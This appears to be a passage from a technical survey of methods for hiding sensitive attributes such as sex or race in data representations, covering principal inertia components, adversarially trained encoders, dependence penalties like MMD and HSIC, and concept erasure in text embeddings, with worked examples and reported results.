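The earlier code that records only whether the score is 2 also leaks nothing, but it carries 0.881 bits. It uses the same f with a starting chance of 0.3 instead of one half, so the chance of heads is 0.3 + 0.7f(x). This equals 1 for a score of 2 and 0 for the others, so the code is no longer random. No encoder that sees only the score can do better, because any code that leaks nothing must mix scores of 1 and 3 in the ratio 4 to 3 and so cannot help a recipient tell them apart. (Linear erasure, covered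 in a later section, arrives at the same release.) The coin toss proves that a leak-free release exists, but it is an inefficient encoder. Calmon and colleagues note that the amount of information it releases can be a loose lower bound on what is possible when X has many values, and can become arbitrarily small when some value is rare.

In a footnote, they add that for a binary S, perfect privacy is achievable only if S and X are independent. This is true only if X is binary too. In the running example, S is binary and X depends on it, yet the release above leaks nothing about S.

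The footnote is right when X is binary. If a lender records only whether the score is 3, the resulting two-by-two table has a PIC of 0.19, and no encoder can release anything from that record without leaking. *A Design Framework for Strongly χ²-Private Data Disclosure* (2020) includes a binary example in which perfect privacy leaves a recipient with an error rate of one half, and allowing some leakage reduces that rate.

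The second case of the theorem matters when S has at least as many values as X. Suppose the example had a third group, whose probabilities for the three scores were the averages of the other two groups' probabilities: 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. S and X would then both have three values, but the smaller of the two PICs would be zero, and releasing whether the score is 2 would still reveal nothing about S. If the third group's probabilities were 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 instead, no leak-free release would exist.

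Most real records have far more possible values than S, so some leak-free release almost always exists. The theorem guarantees that this release carries information about X, but that information may not help with the task. For example, knowing whether the score is 2 does not improve the lender's yes-or-no prediction.

Pooling several people's data can also reduce leakage. Calmon and colleagues show that the smallest PIC for n independent people is the n-th power of the smallest PIC for one person, and that an encoder can bring the ratio of leaked bits to useful bits arbitrarily close to that value or below it. For five people with the two-by-two table above, that value is about 0.0002. But the feature behind this PIC is a product of one feature from each person, much like whether an odd number of them scored 3, and few recipients would have a use for it.

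### Releasing the least revealing features first

When some leakage is acceptable, the PICs suggest an order of release. Wang, Vo and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy with Estimation Guarantees*, measure both leakage and usefulness by the sum of the PICs, which is known as χ²-information. The score in the example has two uncorrelated features. One is whether the score is 2, which leaks nothing. The other is the principal function with values −1.04, 0 and 1.38, which leaks 0.233. Releasing the least revealing feature first gives an upper bound on usefulness:

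$$\chi^2(X;Z)\le 1+\frac{\chi^2(S;Z)}{0.233}.$$

The random encoder described earlier, which releases either the full score or only whether it is 2, reaches this bound for any probability of releasing the full score. For other datasets, the bound may be unachievable because releasing exactly the chosen features could require negative probabilities.

Wang and colleagues prefer the sum of the principal inertia components to maximal correlation, which reflects only the largest component. Someone may be willing to reveal that their age is above some threshold but not the age itself, yet maximal correlation is 1 in both cases because some function of age becomes known exactly. Maximal correlation can also overstate usefulness. If X is a long string of bits and Z records only whether an even number of them are 1, Z has a maximal correlation of 1 with X, although it reveals just one of an enormous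 number of features.

An owner who can list which features to hide and which to disclose can also design the release with a convex program. The program chooses how strongly Z should correlate with each feature, subject to limits on the hidden ones and to the condition that all probabilities are non-negative. Z must have the same overall distribution as X, so that population statistics stay correct. In the example, hiding S completely leaves every score of 2 unchanged and replaces every other score with a random draw, which is 1 with probability 4/7 and 3 with probability 3/7. Recipients learn only whether the original score was 2, but the published scores still have frequencies of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

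The solver doesn't need anyone's value of S, because the first step replaces each hidden feature of S with its best prediction from X. This replacement makes the privacy limit stricter than necessary. In the example, limiting the correlation between Z and that prediction to 0.5 guarantees an error of at least 0.75 in estimating S (coded as −1 and 1), but the actual error is 0.94.

In a synthetic test with two private bits and two noisy copies of them, the program's releases came very close to the upper bound. Wang and colleagues then used American census records, with sex and race as the private data and income and years of education as the useful data. The program could not reveal income while hiding sex and race. Education was linked to sex and race mainly below six years and, to a lesser degree, above twelve.

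### Estimating the components from a sample

All these calculations assume that the designer knows the true probabilities. In practice, the designer counts people in a sample and computes the encoder from the estimated table. Wang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − β, the encoder's true leakage differs from its leakage in a sample of n people by at most

$$\frac{4t}{\min_s P(s)-t},\qquad t=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\big(|\mathcal S||\mathcal X|-\ln\beta\big)},$$

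where |𝒮| and |𝒳| are the numbers of possible values. The bound applies when t is smaller than the frequency of the rarest group. For the three-score example and β = 0.05, it is 0.37 with 10,000 people, which is more than the raw scores leak. With a million people, it falls to 0.034. If one group made up only 1% of those million people, the bound would be 2.9, which is useless because the leakage about a binary S cannot exceed 1.

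This is a worst-case bound, and typical errors are much smaller. For a three-code release that is independent of a binary S, the leakage estimated from a sample of 10,000 people is too high by about 0.0002 on average.

As with total variation, counting fails when most values of X are rare. If every person in the sample has a different record, the table of counts has a maximal correlation of 1 even if S and X are independent. *Correspondence Analysis Using Neural Networks* (Hsu, Salamatian and Calmon, 2019) avoids the table by training two networks, one for S and one for X. Each network outputs several numbers, and training makes the two sets of outputs agree as closely as possible. One network's outputs must be uncorrelated with each other and have a variance of 1, since otherwise the two sets would agree perfectly if both networks always output zero. A final step transforms the outputs into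 pairs, one from each network, whose correlations estimate the square roots of the PICs, largest first.

They tested the networks on data with known answers. For random strings of bits in which noise flipped each bit with probability 0.1, the four strongest correlations are exactly 0.8, and the estimates ranged from 0.788 to 0.801. (Their table lists these values as PICs, but 0.8 is the square root of the PIC by the definition above.) The results for normally distributed data were less accurate:

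| Strand | Reference value | Network estimate |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.698 | 0.701 |
| Second | 0.468 | 0.494 |
| Third | 0.298 | 0.338 |
| Fourth | 0.211 | 0.204 |

The first estimate is almost exact, but the third is 13% too high. This suggests that estimates of maximal correlation may be more reliable than estimates of the smallest PIC, which perfect privacy can depend on.

For a dataset of 39,774 recipes from 20 cuisines, a full table of ingredient combinations would need about 10⁴⁴ rows, even with only the 146 most common ingredients. The networks did much better than a table of only the combinations in the data, estimating the strongest component linking ingredients to cuisine at 0.867 rather than 0.389. For privacy, the main danger is an estimate that is too low, because an attacker may exceed the estimated limit if the networks miss a feature that reveals S.

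### Maximal correlation as a fairness penalty

Maximal correlation does not require dividing people into groups, so it applies to continuous attributes such as age. *Fairness-Aware Learning for Continuous Attributes and Treatments* (Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui, 2019) uses it to extend standard fairness measures to such attributes and turns it into a training penalty. A network can estimate the penalty on mini-batches, the small random samples used in each training step. In the paper's experiments, the method compared favourably with leading methods for binary attributes and could also protect continuous ones.

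Their penalty is χ²-information, the sum of all the PICs, so it is at least as large as the squared maximal correlation, which is the largest PIC. For a binary S the two are equal, since there is only one PIC. For continuous variables they can differ widely. If two normally distributed variables have a correlation of 0.3, the squared maximal correlation is 0.09 and the χ²-information is 0.10. At a correlation of 0.9, they are 0.81 and 4.26, so χ²-information penalizes strong dependence much more heavily than the squared maximal correlation would.

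Grari, Ruf and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features*, criticise the way Mary and colleagues estimate χ²-information, which smooths the data with a Gaussian kernel and may not suit every dataset. They train a prediction model h by minimising

$$\text{prediction error}+\lambda\,\Psi(U,S),$$

where Ψ is a measure of dependence. With U = h(X), the penalty pushes towards demographic parity. With U = h(X) − Y, it pushes towards errors that are independent of S, which they call equalised residuals. In car insurance, for example, young drivers make more claims. Parity requires the same average price at every age, so older drivers generally pay more than they cost the insurer. Equalised residuals allow prices to follow costs, as long as the errors do not depend on age.

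Grari and colleagues offer two choices of Ψ. The first uses a network to estimate χ²-information without a kernel. Apart from sampling error, the estimate never exceeds the true χ²-information, so it does not strictly guarantee an upper bound on maximal correlation, though it always stayed above the squared maximal correlation in their tests with normally distributed data. The second choice estimates maximal correlation directly. One network transforms U and another transforms S, both sets of outputs are standardised within each mini-batch, and the networks are trained to maximise the correlation between them. The prediction model is then trained to reduce that correlation. This avoids over-penalising strong dependence, but how well it works depends on how close the two networks come to finding the most correlated transformations.

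For discrete attributes, *Rényi Fair Inference* (2019) gives an algorithm that is guaranteed to converge, but only to a point where no small step gives a first-order improvement. In its experiments, the classifier was more accurate at a given level of unfairness in error rates. *A Maximal Correlation Approach to Imposing Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) extends the definition from the strongest pair of functions to the k strongest pairs. This matters for attributes with many values, because a penalty on the strongest pair alone does not reward weakening the others.

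Grari and colleagues penalise the output of one prediction model. A data producer would have to apply the penalty to the whole representation Z, which has many more features for the networks to search.

These penalties can also miss leaks about rare values. If Z identifies only the oldest 1% of people, as in the earlier example, the maximal correlation between Z and age is 1, the same as if Z revealed every person's exact age. Yet 37% of random mini-batches of 100 people contain nobody from that 1%, and a penalty computed on one of those batches cannot detect the leak.

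## Training an encoder against an adversary

A network trained to predict S from Z can measure their dependence, because better predictions mean that Z reveals more about S. Adversarial training uses this measure as a penalty. An adversary network learns to predict S while the encoder learns to make those predictions fail. Most practical methods for fair or private representations worked this way by the time *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning* (Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti, 2021) appeared. The approach is now mainly of historical interest, although some researchers still used it in 2026.

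### Three networks and one loss

The encoder turns X into Z. A task network takes Z and predicts Y, rebuilds X, or does both, with loss L_task. The adversary also takes Z and gives each value s of the sensitive attribute a probability q(s|Z). Its loss is the log-loss L_S = −E log q(S|Z). The three networks play the game

$$\min_{\text{encoder, task network}}\;\max_{\text{adversary}}\;\; L_{\text{task}}-\lambda L_S.$$

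The adversary affects only L_S, so it maximises the expression by predicting S as well as it can. The encoder must keep L_task low while raising L_S, and λ sets the balance between the two. Without L_task, the encoder could minimise the expression by giving everyone the same code.

Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, train the networks in alternation:

1. Draw a small random batch of people and compute their codes and losses.
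2. Adjust the adversary's weights to lower L_S, leaving the other networks alone.
3. Draw a new batch and adjust the encoder and task network to lower L_task − λL_S, leaving the adversary alone.
4. Repeat until the time runs out.

In theory, the adversary should reach its optimum before every encoder step. Edwards and Storkey consider this unrealistic and offer no guarantee that the alternating training converges. Huang, Kairouz and colleagues come closer to it in *Context-Aware Generative Adversarial Privacy* (2017) by giving the adversary several passes through the data for each pass of the encoder.

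Gradient reversal lets all three networks learn in the same step. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, devised it to help a classifier trained on one kind of data work on another. They put an extra layer between the encoder and the adversary. The layer passes Z forward unchanged, but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. The adversary therefore learns normally, while each encoder weight θ follows

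$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\mu\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{task}}}{\partial\theta}-\lambda\frac{\partial L_S}{\partial\theta}\right),$$

where μ is the step size. Suppose that increasing θ raises the task loss at a rate of 0.2 and the adversary's loss at a rate of 0.5. With λ = 1, the bracket is −0.3, so the step increases θ and accepts a worse task loss in order to hide S. With λ = 0.2, the bracket is 0.1 and the step decreases θ.

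Edwards and Storkey took inspiration from a longer paper on the same method, *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015). There, S is the source of the data, such as book reviews or kitchen appliance reviews.

### What the adversary's loss measures

As with the privacy funnel, the average log-loss of an ideal adversary, which gives every code z the true probabilities P(S|z), is H(S|Z) = H(S) − I(S;Z). The game therefore reduces to

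$$\min_{\text{encoder, task network}}\; L_{\text{task}}+\lambda I(S;Z)-\lambda H(S).$$

The encoder maximises H(S|Z), the uncertainty about the sensitive attribute S that remains given the representation Z. Because H(S) is constant, this minimises the mutual information I(S;Z), as Huang and colleagues show. The method avoids estimating the distribution of Z, which is the hard part of computing I(S;Z) directly.

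A real adversary's loss is higher, by the average divergence between the true probabilities and its predictions:

$$H(S)-L_S=I(S;Z)-\mathbb E_Z\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(S\mid Z)\,\|\,q(S\mid Z)\big)\le I(S;Z).$$

The estimated leak is therefore a lower bound on the true leak when the adversary is tested on new people. On its own training data, an overfitted adversary can also overestimate the leak. With the raw scores of the running example, an ideal adversary has a loss of 0.82 bits, which gives the correct leak of 0.18 bits. An adversary that can only distinguish a score of 3 from the others gives an estimate of 0.15 bits.

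An adversary that is too simple can miss the leak entirely. In the earlier case, everyone with S=1 scores 2 and everyone else scores 1 or 3, so the score determines S exactly. Yet a logistic regression on the score predicts S no better than a coin toss, which gives an estimated leak of zero.

The formula also explains most of the failures described below. The encoder can lower the left-hand side by removing information about S or by widening the gap between this adversary and an ideal one, and the loss rewards both equally.

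Changing the adversary's loss changes the kind of attacker it represents. Under squared error, the ideal adversary predicts the mean of S for each code. Sadeghi and colleagues warn that defeating such an adversary doesn't guarantee that the code is independent of S. For example, if one code is assigned only to 40-year-olds and another to equal numbers of 20- and 60-year-olds, the best prediction is 40 for both, even though their age distributions differ.

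*Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models* (Kairouz, Liao and colleagues, 2019) uses a family of losses with a parameter α. The loss is log-loss at α = 1 and approaches plain accuracy as α grows. For a score of 3 in the running example, the ideal adversary gives S=1 a probability of 83% at α = 1 and 96% at α = 2, and this probability approaches 100% as α goes to infinity.

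Kairouz and colleagues state that the game enforces fairness for every α, but this is not true when the adversary is scored on plain accuracy and the groups differ in size. Suppose two-thirds of people are men, and Z has two equally common codes, one with 50% men and the other with 83%. Seeing Z gives the adversary no advantage, because "man" is at least as accurate a guess as "woman" for both codes. Yet a lender who approves everyone with the second code and no one else approves 62.5% of men and 25% of women.

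### The same game for fairness and privacy

Edwards and Storkey applied the method to both fairness and privacy in one paper. For fairness, they used two datasets. In the American census records, S was sex and Y was income. In about 100,000 hospital records, S was whether the patient was Caucasian and Y was readmission. They compared their encoder with the prototypes of Zemel and colleagues by accuracy minus t times the parity gap, for t from 0 to 3. They ran each method with 100 random settings on each of five splits of the data. The adversarial encoder scored higher at every t on both datasets, and the difference was statistically significant for most values of t on the census data and for t up to about 2 on the hospital data. These scores measure the decisions of a predictor trained together with the encoder, so they do not show whether a new network could recover S.

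For privacy, they removed printed surnames from photographs of faces. S indicated whether a photograph had text on it, and Z was the whole altered photograph. There was no task label, so the encoder only had to change each image as little as possible while preventing the adversary from detecting text. The training data did not include pairs of the same photograph with and without text, which would be hard to collect in practice. The results looked plausible at normal size but had visible flaws when enlarged.

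Huang and colleagues developed the privacy side under the name generative adversarial privacy. Their encoder releases altered data in the same form as the original, and a limit D on the distortion d replaces the weight λ:

$$\min_{\text{encoder}}\;\max_{\text{adversary}}\;-L_S\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E\,d(Z,X)\le D.$$

A penalty for any distortion above D enforces the limit, and its weight increases as training proceeds. Two years later, Kairouz and colleagues, including several researchers from the earlier work, used the same equation for fairness. They call the result a universal representation because training does not require a task label.

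The first test of the method used artificial data for which the best encoder could be calculated. The sensitive attribute S shifts the average of each normally distributed feature up or down, and the encoder adds noise. The best encoder concentrates the noise on features with large shifts relative to their natural variation. Suppose two features have variance 1 and shifts of ±2 and ±0.5, and the encoder can add a total noise variance of 1. For two equal groups, the best attacker's accuracy falls from 98% to 93% if all the noise goes into the first feature, but only to 95% if the encoder splits the noise equally. With 32 features, the best attacker's accuracy against the trained encoder was within about 0.7 percentage points of its accuracy against the best possible noise. This encoder had to learn only an offset and a noise level for each feature, which is much easier than learning a general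 network.

On the census data, classifiers originally predicted income with 84.5% accuracy and sex with 85%. The encoder reduced accuracy on sex to 66%, the same as guessing "male" every time, while income accuracy stayed at about 82%. As the earlier example shows, this drop does not prove that sex was hidden, so the parity gap matters too. The gap fell from 0.2 to nearly zero, but income accuracy then dropped to about 79%. Guessing "low income" every time would be right about 76% of the time, so much of the useful information was gone.

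Not knowing the task lowered accuracy. At a parity gap of 0.06, the representation of Madras and colleagues, trained with income as the known task, gave accuracy 2.5 points higher than one trained without knowing the task. Hiding more attributes was also harder. When Kairouz and colleagues hid sex and family relationship together, a classifier could still identify the relationship 45% of the time, compared with 40% for always guessing the most common one.

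### A different adversary for each fairness criterion

Madras and colleagues replace log-loss with a score that matches the fairness criterion. For demographic parity, an adversary that makes a yes-or-no guess h about S scores

$$P(h=0\mid S=0)+P(h=1\mid S=1)-1.$$

The best possible score is the total variation between the groups, the cap on the parity gap described earlier. For equalised odds, the adversary also sees Y, and its score is the sum of the same expression over the two labels:

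$$\sum_{y\in\{0,1\}}\big[P(h=0\mid S=0,Y=y)+P(h=1\mid S=1,Y=y)-1\big].$$

As before, the adversary can use any decision as a guess about group membership. If it guesses separately for each label, its score for a label equals the difference between the groups' approval rates among people with that label. Its total score is the gap in true positive rates plus the gap in false positive rates, so the best adversary scores at least that much. Equal opportunity, a weaker criterion, equalises only one of these rates and so needs only one label's term.

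The two scores rank the codes of the running example very differently:

| What Z records | Best parity score | Best equalised-odds score |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the score is 2 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Whether the score is 3 | 0.40 | 0 |
| The score itself | 0.40 | 0.27 |

Averaging within groups also protects small groups. If people with S=1 made up 5% of the population instead of half, the raw scores would leak 0.04 bits instead of 0.18. An encoder trained with log-loss would then be penalised much less for a dependence that still allows a parity gap of 0.4. The matched score stays at 0.4, but it can be difficult to optimise with gradients.

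On the census data, the adversary matched to a fairness criterion tended to give the best accuracy when unfairness was low. Results were uneven at higher levels of unfairness, which Madras and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

Their best-known experiment tested whether an encoder could be reused for new prediction tasks. They trained it on insurance records of over 60,000 patients. S was whether a patient was over 70, and the label for equalised odds was an index of mortality risk. They then froze the encoder and trained ordinary classifiers on its codes, without a fairness constraint, to predict whether a patient had claimed for each of ten groups of conditions.

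The adversarial representation gave the smallest equalised-odds gap of five methods on seven of the ten tasks. For one group of respiratory conditions, the gap was 0.05, compared with 0.18 for a classifier trained on the original data. The paper reports an average reduction of about 20%, but its task-by-task figures imply about 40%. Accuracy was only slightly lower than for the other transferred representations. An adversary given only the predictions and labels, not the representation Z, did not provide the same benefit.

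This result is encouraging, but no theorem guarantees it, because conditional independence covers only the label used in training. The codes also still revealed some information about age. A new network guessed the age group from them with 76.1% accuracy, while always guessing the larger group would give about 74%. With codes from an ordinary network, the accuracy was 78.7%.

### How the game fails

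| Failure | What goes wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary too weak or too slow | It misses information that Z still contains | It predicts S no better than chance, but a larger or longer-trained network recovers S |
| Adversary too strong | The encoder receives almost no gradient | The adversary stays nearly perfect and Z hardly changes |
| Cycling | The encoder and adversary keep undoing each other's progress | Losses swing without settling, and leakage depends on when training stops |
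| Collapse | Nearly everyone gets the same code | The adversary and the task network both do no better than chance |
| Encoder fitted to one adversary | The encoder exploits that network's mistakes | The adversary does worse than chance, or a new network of the same design recovers S |

With log-loss, an overly strong adversary leaves the encoder with very little gradient. If the adversary gives the true group a probability of 0.999, the gradient that reaches the encoder contains a factor of 1 − 0.999 = 0.001. Edwards and Storkey tried skipping the adversary's update when its accuracy was above 90%, and the encoder's update when the adversary's accuracy was below 60%, but this helped only sometimes.

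Even a game with two numbers can cycle. Suppose the encoder controls a, the adversary controls b, and the loss is ab. The encoder lowers the loss with the step a ← a − 0.1b, while the adversary raises it with b ← b + 0.1a. The solution is a = b = 0. But if both move at once, every step multiplies a² + b² by 1.01, so the point (a, b) spirals outwards and is 1.6 times as far from the solution after 100 steps. If they take turns, the point still circles the solution but no longer drifts outwards.

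Feng, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Fair Representations via an Adversarial Framework*, saw the last failure when they ran the methods of Edwards and Storkey and of Madras and colleagues on census data. The adversary could not predict sex during training, but afterwards a new classifier with the same architecture usually predicted it well. The paper omits the detailed results because the two methods were too unstable, so how much information about sex remained is unknown.

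The adversary's loss curve is not enough to tell whether training worked. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) compares runs with and without the adversarial term. The adversary's loss falls sharply without the term, but rises and then levels off when it is included. The paper treats this pattern and the weak correlations between predicted and true attributes as evidence of successful removal. But a loss that rises and levels off could also come from collapse, a weak adversary or an encoder fitted to one adversary. Distinguishing these cases requires training new probes on the frozen codes, which a later section covers.

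*Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) steadies training by dampening the interaction between the encoder and the adversary, and makes the encoder more complex as training proceeds. It warns that a strong adversary may still find sensitive information that a weak one missed, and suggests training against several adversaries of increasing strength.

### Rewarding uncertainty instead of mistakes

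The basic game trains the encoder to make the adversary's predictions wrong, which is different from making them uncertain. *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* (Roy and Boddeti, 2019) gives an example with three possible values of S, where the first is correct. The predictions (0.33, 0.17, 0.50) and (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) have the same log-loss, but only the second is completely uninformative. With two groups, the encoder's objective is best met when the adversary assigns high probability to the wrong one, but reversing the adversary's answers then reveals S.

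The encoder can instead maximise the entropy of the adversary's prediction, which pushes the predicted probabilities towards being equal, while the adversary still minimises its log-loss. For an ideal adversary, the average entropy and the average log-loss both equal H(S|Z), so the change matters only because real adversaries are imperfect. The encoder's update no longer uses S, so it can also learn from people whose S wasn't recorded. But maximising entropy doesn't solve the problem of a weak adversary, whose predicted probabilities can be close to equal even when Z reveals S.

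*Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (2025) refines this approach by maximising entropy separately within subgroups of the sensitive values. On the census data, it reports 85% accuracy on income and 62% on sex, the lowest figure for sex among eight methods. But about 67% of people in the data are men, so a network that ignored Z and always answered "man" would beat 62%. The figure therefore reflects the quality of the guessing network more than the information about sex in Z. The same comparison gives 67% for the prototypes of Zemel and colleagues, even though a random forest recovered sex from them almost perfectly in the tests described earlier.

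### Replacing the classifier with a Wasserstein critic

Feng and colleagues address vanishing gradients by replacing the classifier with a critic, a function D that gives each code a number. The critic maximises the difference between the groups' average values of D(Z), and the encoder reduces it. If D can be any function with a slope of at most 1, the largest difference is the Wasserstein distance, which shrinks as the groups' codes move closer together, even when they do not overlap. Training can therefore bring the critic close to its optimum before every encoder step without making the encoder's gradients vanish. Feng and colleagues limit the slope by clipping the critic's weights to a fixed range after each update.

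When S was race in the census data, the average predicted chance of a high income ranged from 0.15 to 0.26 across five groups before removal and was about 0.24 in every group afterwards. However, the F1 score for predicting income fell sharply, from 0.64 to 0.42.

But their critic is linear, so it can detect only differences between the groups' average codes. In the earlier example where people with S=1 score 2 and the others score 1 or 3, a linear critic measures a distance of 0, while the true Wasserstein distance is 1. Feng and colleagues say their method prevents any classifier from predicting S better than chance, but a linear critic cannot guarantee this. The logistic regression they used to test decisions is also linear in Z and could miss the same dependence. The earlier problem of shrunken codes also remains, since the decoder can scale them back up.

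### What has replaced it

Some recent work still uses the original adversarial game. *FairViT-GAN* (2025), which predicts ratings of facial beauty, uses the same encoder update as gradient reversal. *FairITR* (2026), which learns rules for assigning treatments to individuals, treats instability as a known problem and adds a second penalty in case the adversary fails, the squared covariance between S and each output of the network. This penalty is easy to compute and does not depend on an adversary, but it misses any difference between groups that leaves their average outputs equal.

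Much of the newer research replaces the adversary with a measure of dependence that needs no training. Sadeghi and colleagues use a simplified version of HSIC and restrict the encoder to kernel functions. This gives a formula for the best encoder, so no adversarial training is needed. The next section covers methods that still train a network but penalise a fixed measure of dependence.

An adversary can also be used to test an encoder before release. In *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, the algorithm uses part of the data to propose an encoder and train an adversary against it. It then uses the adversary's predictions on the remaining data to decide whether to release the encoder. If the encoder fails this test, the algorithm returns no solution.

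## Training an encoder with a dependence penalty

An adversary measures leakage only as well as its training allows. A dependence penalty replaces the adversary with a quantity D that a program can compute directly from a batch of codes, which leaves a single loss to minimise:

$$L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,D(Z,S).$$

D can be MMD, HSIC or any other measure that needs no training of its own. The encoder then trains without an adversary, but it can still retain information about the sensitive attribute that D does not detect.

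### A decoder that already has S

Louizos, Swersky and colleagues built an early model of this kind in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (2015). Its decoder rebuilds X from Z and S together, as in the conditional privacy funnel, so storing S in Z would be redundant. In the three-score example, identifying the score takes 1.57 bits without S and 1.39 bits with it, so Z can leave out the 0.18 bits of information that the score carries about S.

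This discourages the encoder from storing S but doesn't prevent it. Louizos and colleagues also train Z to predict Y, because a code learned without labels may be useless for a task that correlates with S. With such a task, learning to predict Y can bring information about S back into Z, so they add an MMD penalty on the difference between the groups' codes. *Hierarchical VampPrior Variational Fair Auto-Encoder* (2018) gives the same reason for adding a penalty to a later version of the model. *Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders* (2018) uses an adversary instead of an MMD penalty.

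Computing MMD exactly requires comparing every pair of people in a batch. Louizos and colleagues avoid this by computing 500 random features of the code, each using a cosine wave with a random direction and frequency. The squared distance between the two groups' average features approximates the squared MMD, and the computing time grows with the batch size rather than its square. For more than two groups, they compare each group with the whole population and add the results.

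The model still leaked sex in the census tests described earlier, possibly because its encoder receives S as an input.

### Penalising the bits that group membership saves

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2022), in *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization*, measure dependence by the cost of storing the codes. Their method, FaRM, cleans text embeddings, the rows of numbers that a language model computes from a text. For n people whose codes have d features, the rate is

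$$R(Z)=\tfrac12\log_2\det\!\Big(I+\frac{d}{n\varepsilon^2}Z^{\top}Z\Big),$$

roughly the number of bits per person needed to store the codes to precision ε. Similar codes need few bits, and widely spread codes need many. Let R_S(Z) be the average rate when each group has its own storage scheme. If the task is known, FaRM minimises the prediction error plus λ[R(Z) − R_S(Z)]. The bracket is the number of bits saved by knowing each person's group. Without a task, this penalty would shrink all the codes together, so FaRM maximises R(Z) + R_S(Z) instead.

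One test of FaRM used Bias in Bios, a collection of biographies labelled with gender and one of 28 professions. Without using the profession labels, FaRM cut a probe's accuracy on gender from 99.6% to 55.6%, close to the 53.9% from always guessing the majority gender. Accuracy on profession fell from 80.9% to 55.8%. With an earlier method that removes linear traces of gender, accuracy was 77.8% on profession but 94.9% on gender.

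The rate depends only on the averages of squares and products of features, so it can miss even a complete leak. For example, if every man has the code (1, −1) and every woman has (−1, 1), the code reveals sex exactly, but the penalty is zero because the squares and products are the same in both groups. Akbari and colleagues tested FaRM and other earlier methods with a stronger set of attackers. They found that all of these methods left the sensitive attribute at least 8 percentage points more predictable than chance on their main benchmarks.

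### Obliviator, one round at a time

Akbari and colleagues use HSIC, the kernel measure of dependence, both to remove S and to preserve other information. Their method, Obliviator, takes finished embeddings from a language model and passes them through a series of small encoders. Each round has three steps:

1. **Train an encoder.** It turns the current input Xᵢ into a code Z by minimising

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,S)-\tau_Y\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,Y)-\tau_X\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,X)-\tau_i\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,X_i),$$

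where X is the original embedding. Without task labels, the term with Y drops out.

2. **Solve an eigenvalue problem.** The solution gives features f(Z) that have zero covariance with every function of S in the kernel's space. Among these, it selects the features with the strongest covariance with functions of Xᵢ, X and, where available, Y.

3. **Pass the features on.** Their values become the input to the next round's encoder.

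In the three-score example, a feature has zero covariance with S only if it takes the same value for scores of 1 and 3. The eigenvalue step therefore finds the leak-free code, which records only whether the score is 2, in the first round. Real embeddings need more rounds because zero covariance only makes each feature's average the same across groups. Two features can each have the same average in both groups and still reveal S in combination. The next encoder can reduce this dependence because HSIC also measures dependence between S and nonlinear functions of several features.

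The terms with X and Xᵢ are useful even when task labels are available. HSIC sums many components of dependence into one number, and training tends to lose the weak ones. A component that is very weak in the covariance with Y may be stronger in the covariance with the original embedding.

Working gradually also helps because removing the sensitive attribute conflicts with preserving other information. When Akbari and colleagues trained a single encoder on the same loss, accuracy on gender and profession fell at first, then levelled off and oscillated before accuracy on gender reached chance. With a four-layer encoder, neural-network probes could no longer predict gender, but a support vector machine, a kernel-based classifier, still predicted it with about 80% accuracy.

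On Bias in Bios, the full method brought the accuracy of predicting gender from the representations close to chance. With embeddings from BERT, an older language model, the root-mean-square gap in true positive rates between men and women fell from 0.157 to 0.046. Without task labels, the whole process took 483 seconds, and reducing gender accuracy from 60% to chance took two-thirds of that time.

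A second dataset, DIAL, contains tweets and uses dialect as a stand-in for the author's race. To test the effect of correlation between sentiment and dialect, Akbari and colleagues varied the share of happy tweets written in African-American English and gave sad tweets the opposite mix. They then removed information about race, without using the sentiment labels, until probes could predict it with only 55% accuracy.

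| Happy tweets in African-American English | Sentiment accuracy before | Sentiment accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 57.8% |

Akbari and colleagues attribute the growing loss to skewed samples, which give a biased estimate of the true dependence. The correlation between sentiment and race also limits any method. In the last row, sentiment alone predicts race 80% of the time, so an encoder that hides race in that sample must also hide much of the sentiment.

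### Keeping everything except S

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, return to a decoder that receives S. Their encoder sees only X and adds no noise. Training minimises

$$\mathbb E\,\|X-d(Z,S)\|^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,S),$$

where d is the decoder. The method uses no task labels and needs only one round of training. Its ideal version is the privacy funnel with leakage fixed at zero, which keeps as much information about X as independence allows.

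For an encoder without noise whose codes are independent of S,

$$I(X;Z)=H(X\mid S)-H(X\mid Z,S).$$

The first term on the right depends only on the data. The second is the uncertainty about X that remains when the decoder has both Z and S. Perfect reconstruction makes the second term zero, so Z keeps H(X|S) bits, the most that any such code can keep. Simai and colleagues prove this and conclude that perfect reconstruction and independence together are enough for ideal removal.

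The theorem doesn't guarantee that a code can meet both conditions. In the three-score example, the maximum would be 1.39 bits, but the best leak-free code keeps only 0.88 bits. The difference of 0.51 bits arises because the decoder, even with S, cannot always tell a score of 1 from a score of 3.

To show that Z keeps everything except S, Simai and colleagues assume that X is a one-to-one function of S and an unobserved remainder U, so X determines both. They also assume that U is independent of S. Then H(X|S) = H(U), and an ideal code keeps all the information in U.

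The independence assumption is harder to defend. The code should keep the profession of the person in a biography, but far more women work in some professions than in others, so keeping profession in full would also reveal something about gender.

If the assumption fails, the two training conditions may still hold but guarantee less. Suppose each record contains a person's sex and height. A code that gives the person's height rank within their sex is independent of sex, and a decoder with both the code and the sex can recover the exact height. But the median woman and the median man have the same code despite their different heights, so a recipient who needs heights in centimetres cannot get them from the code alone.

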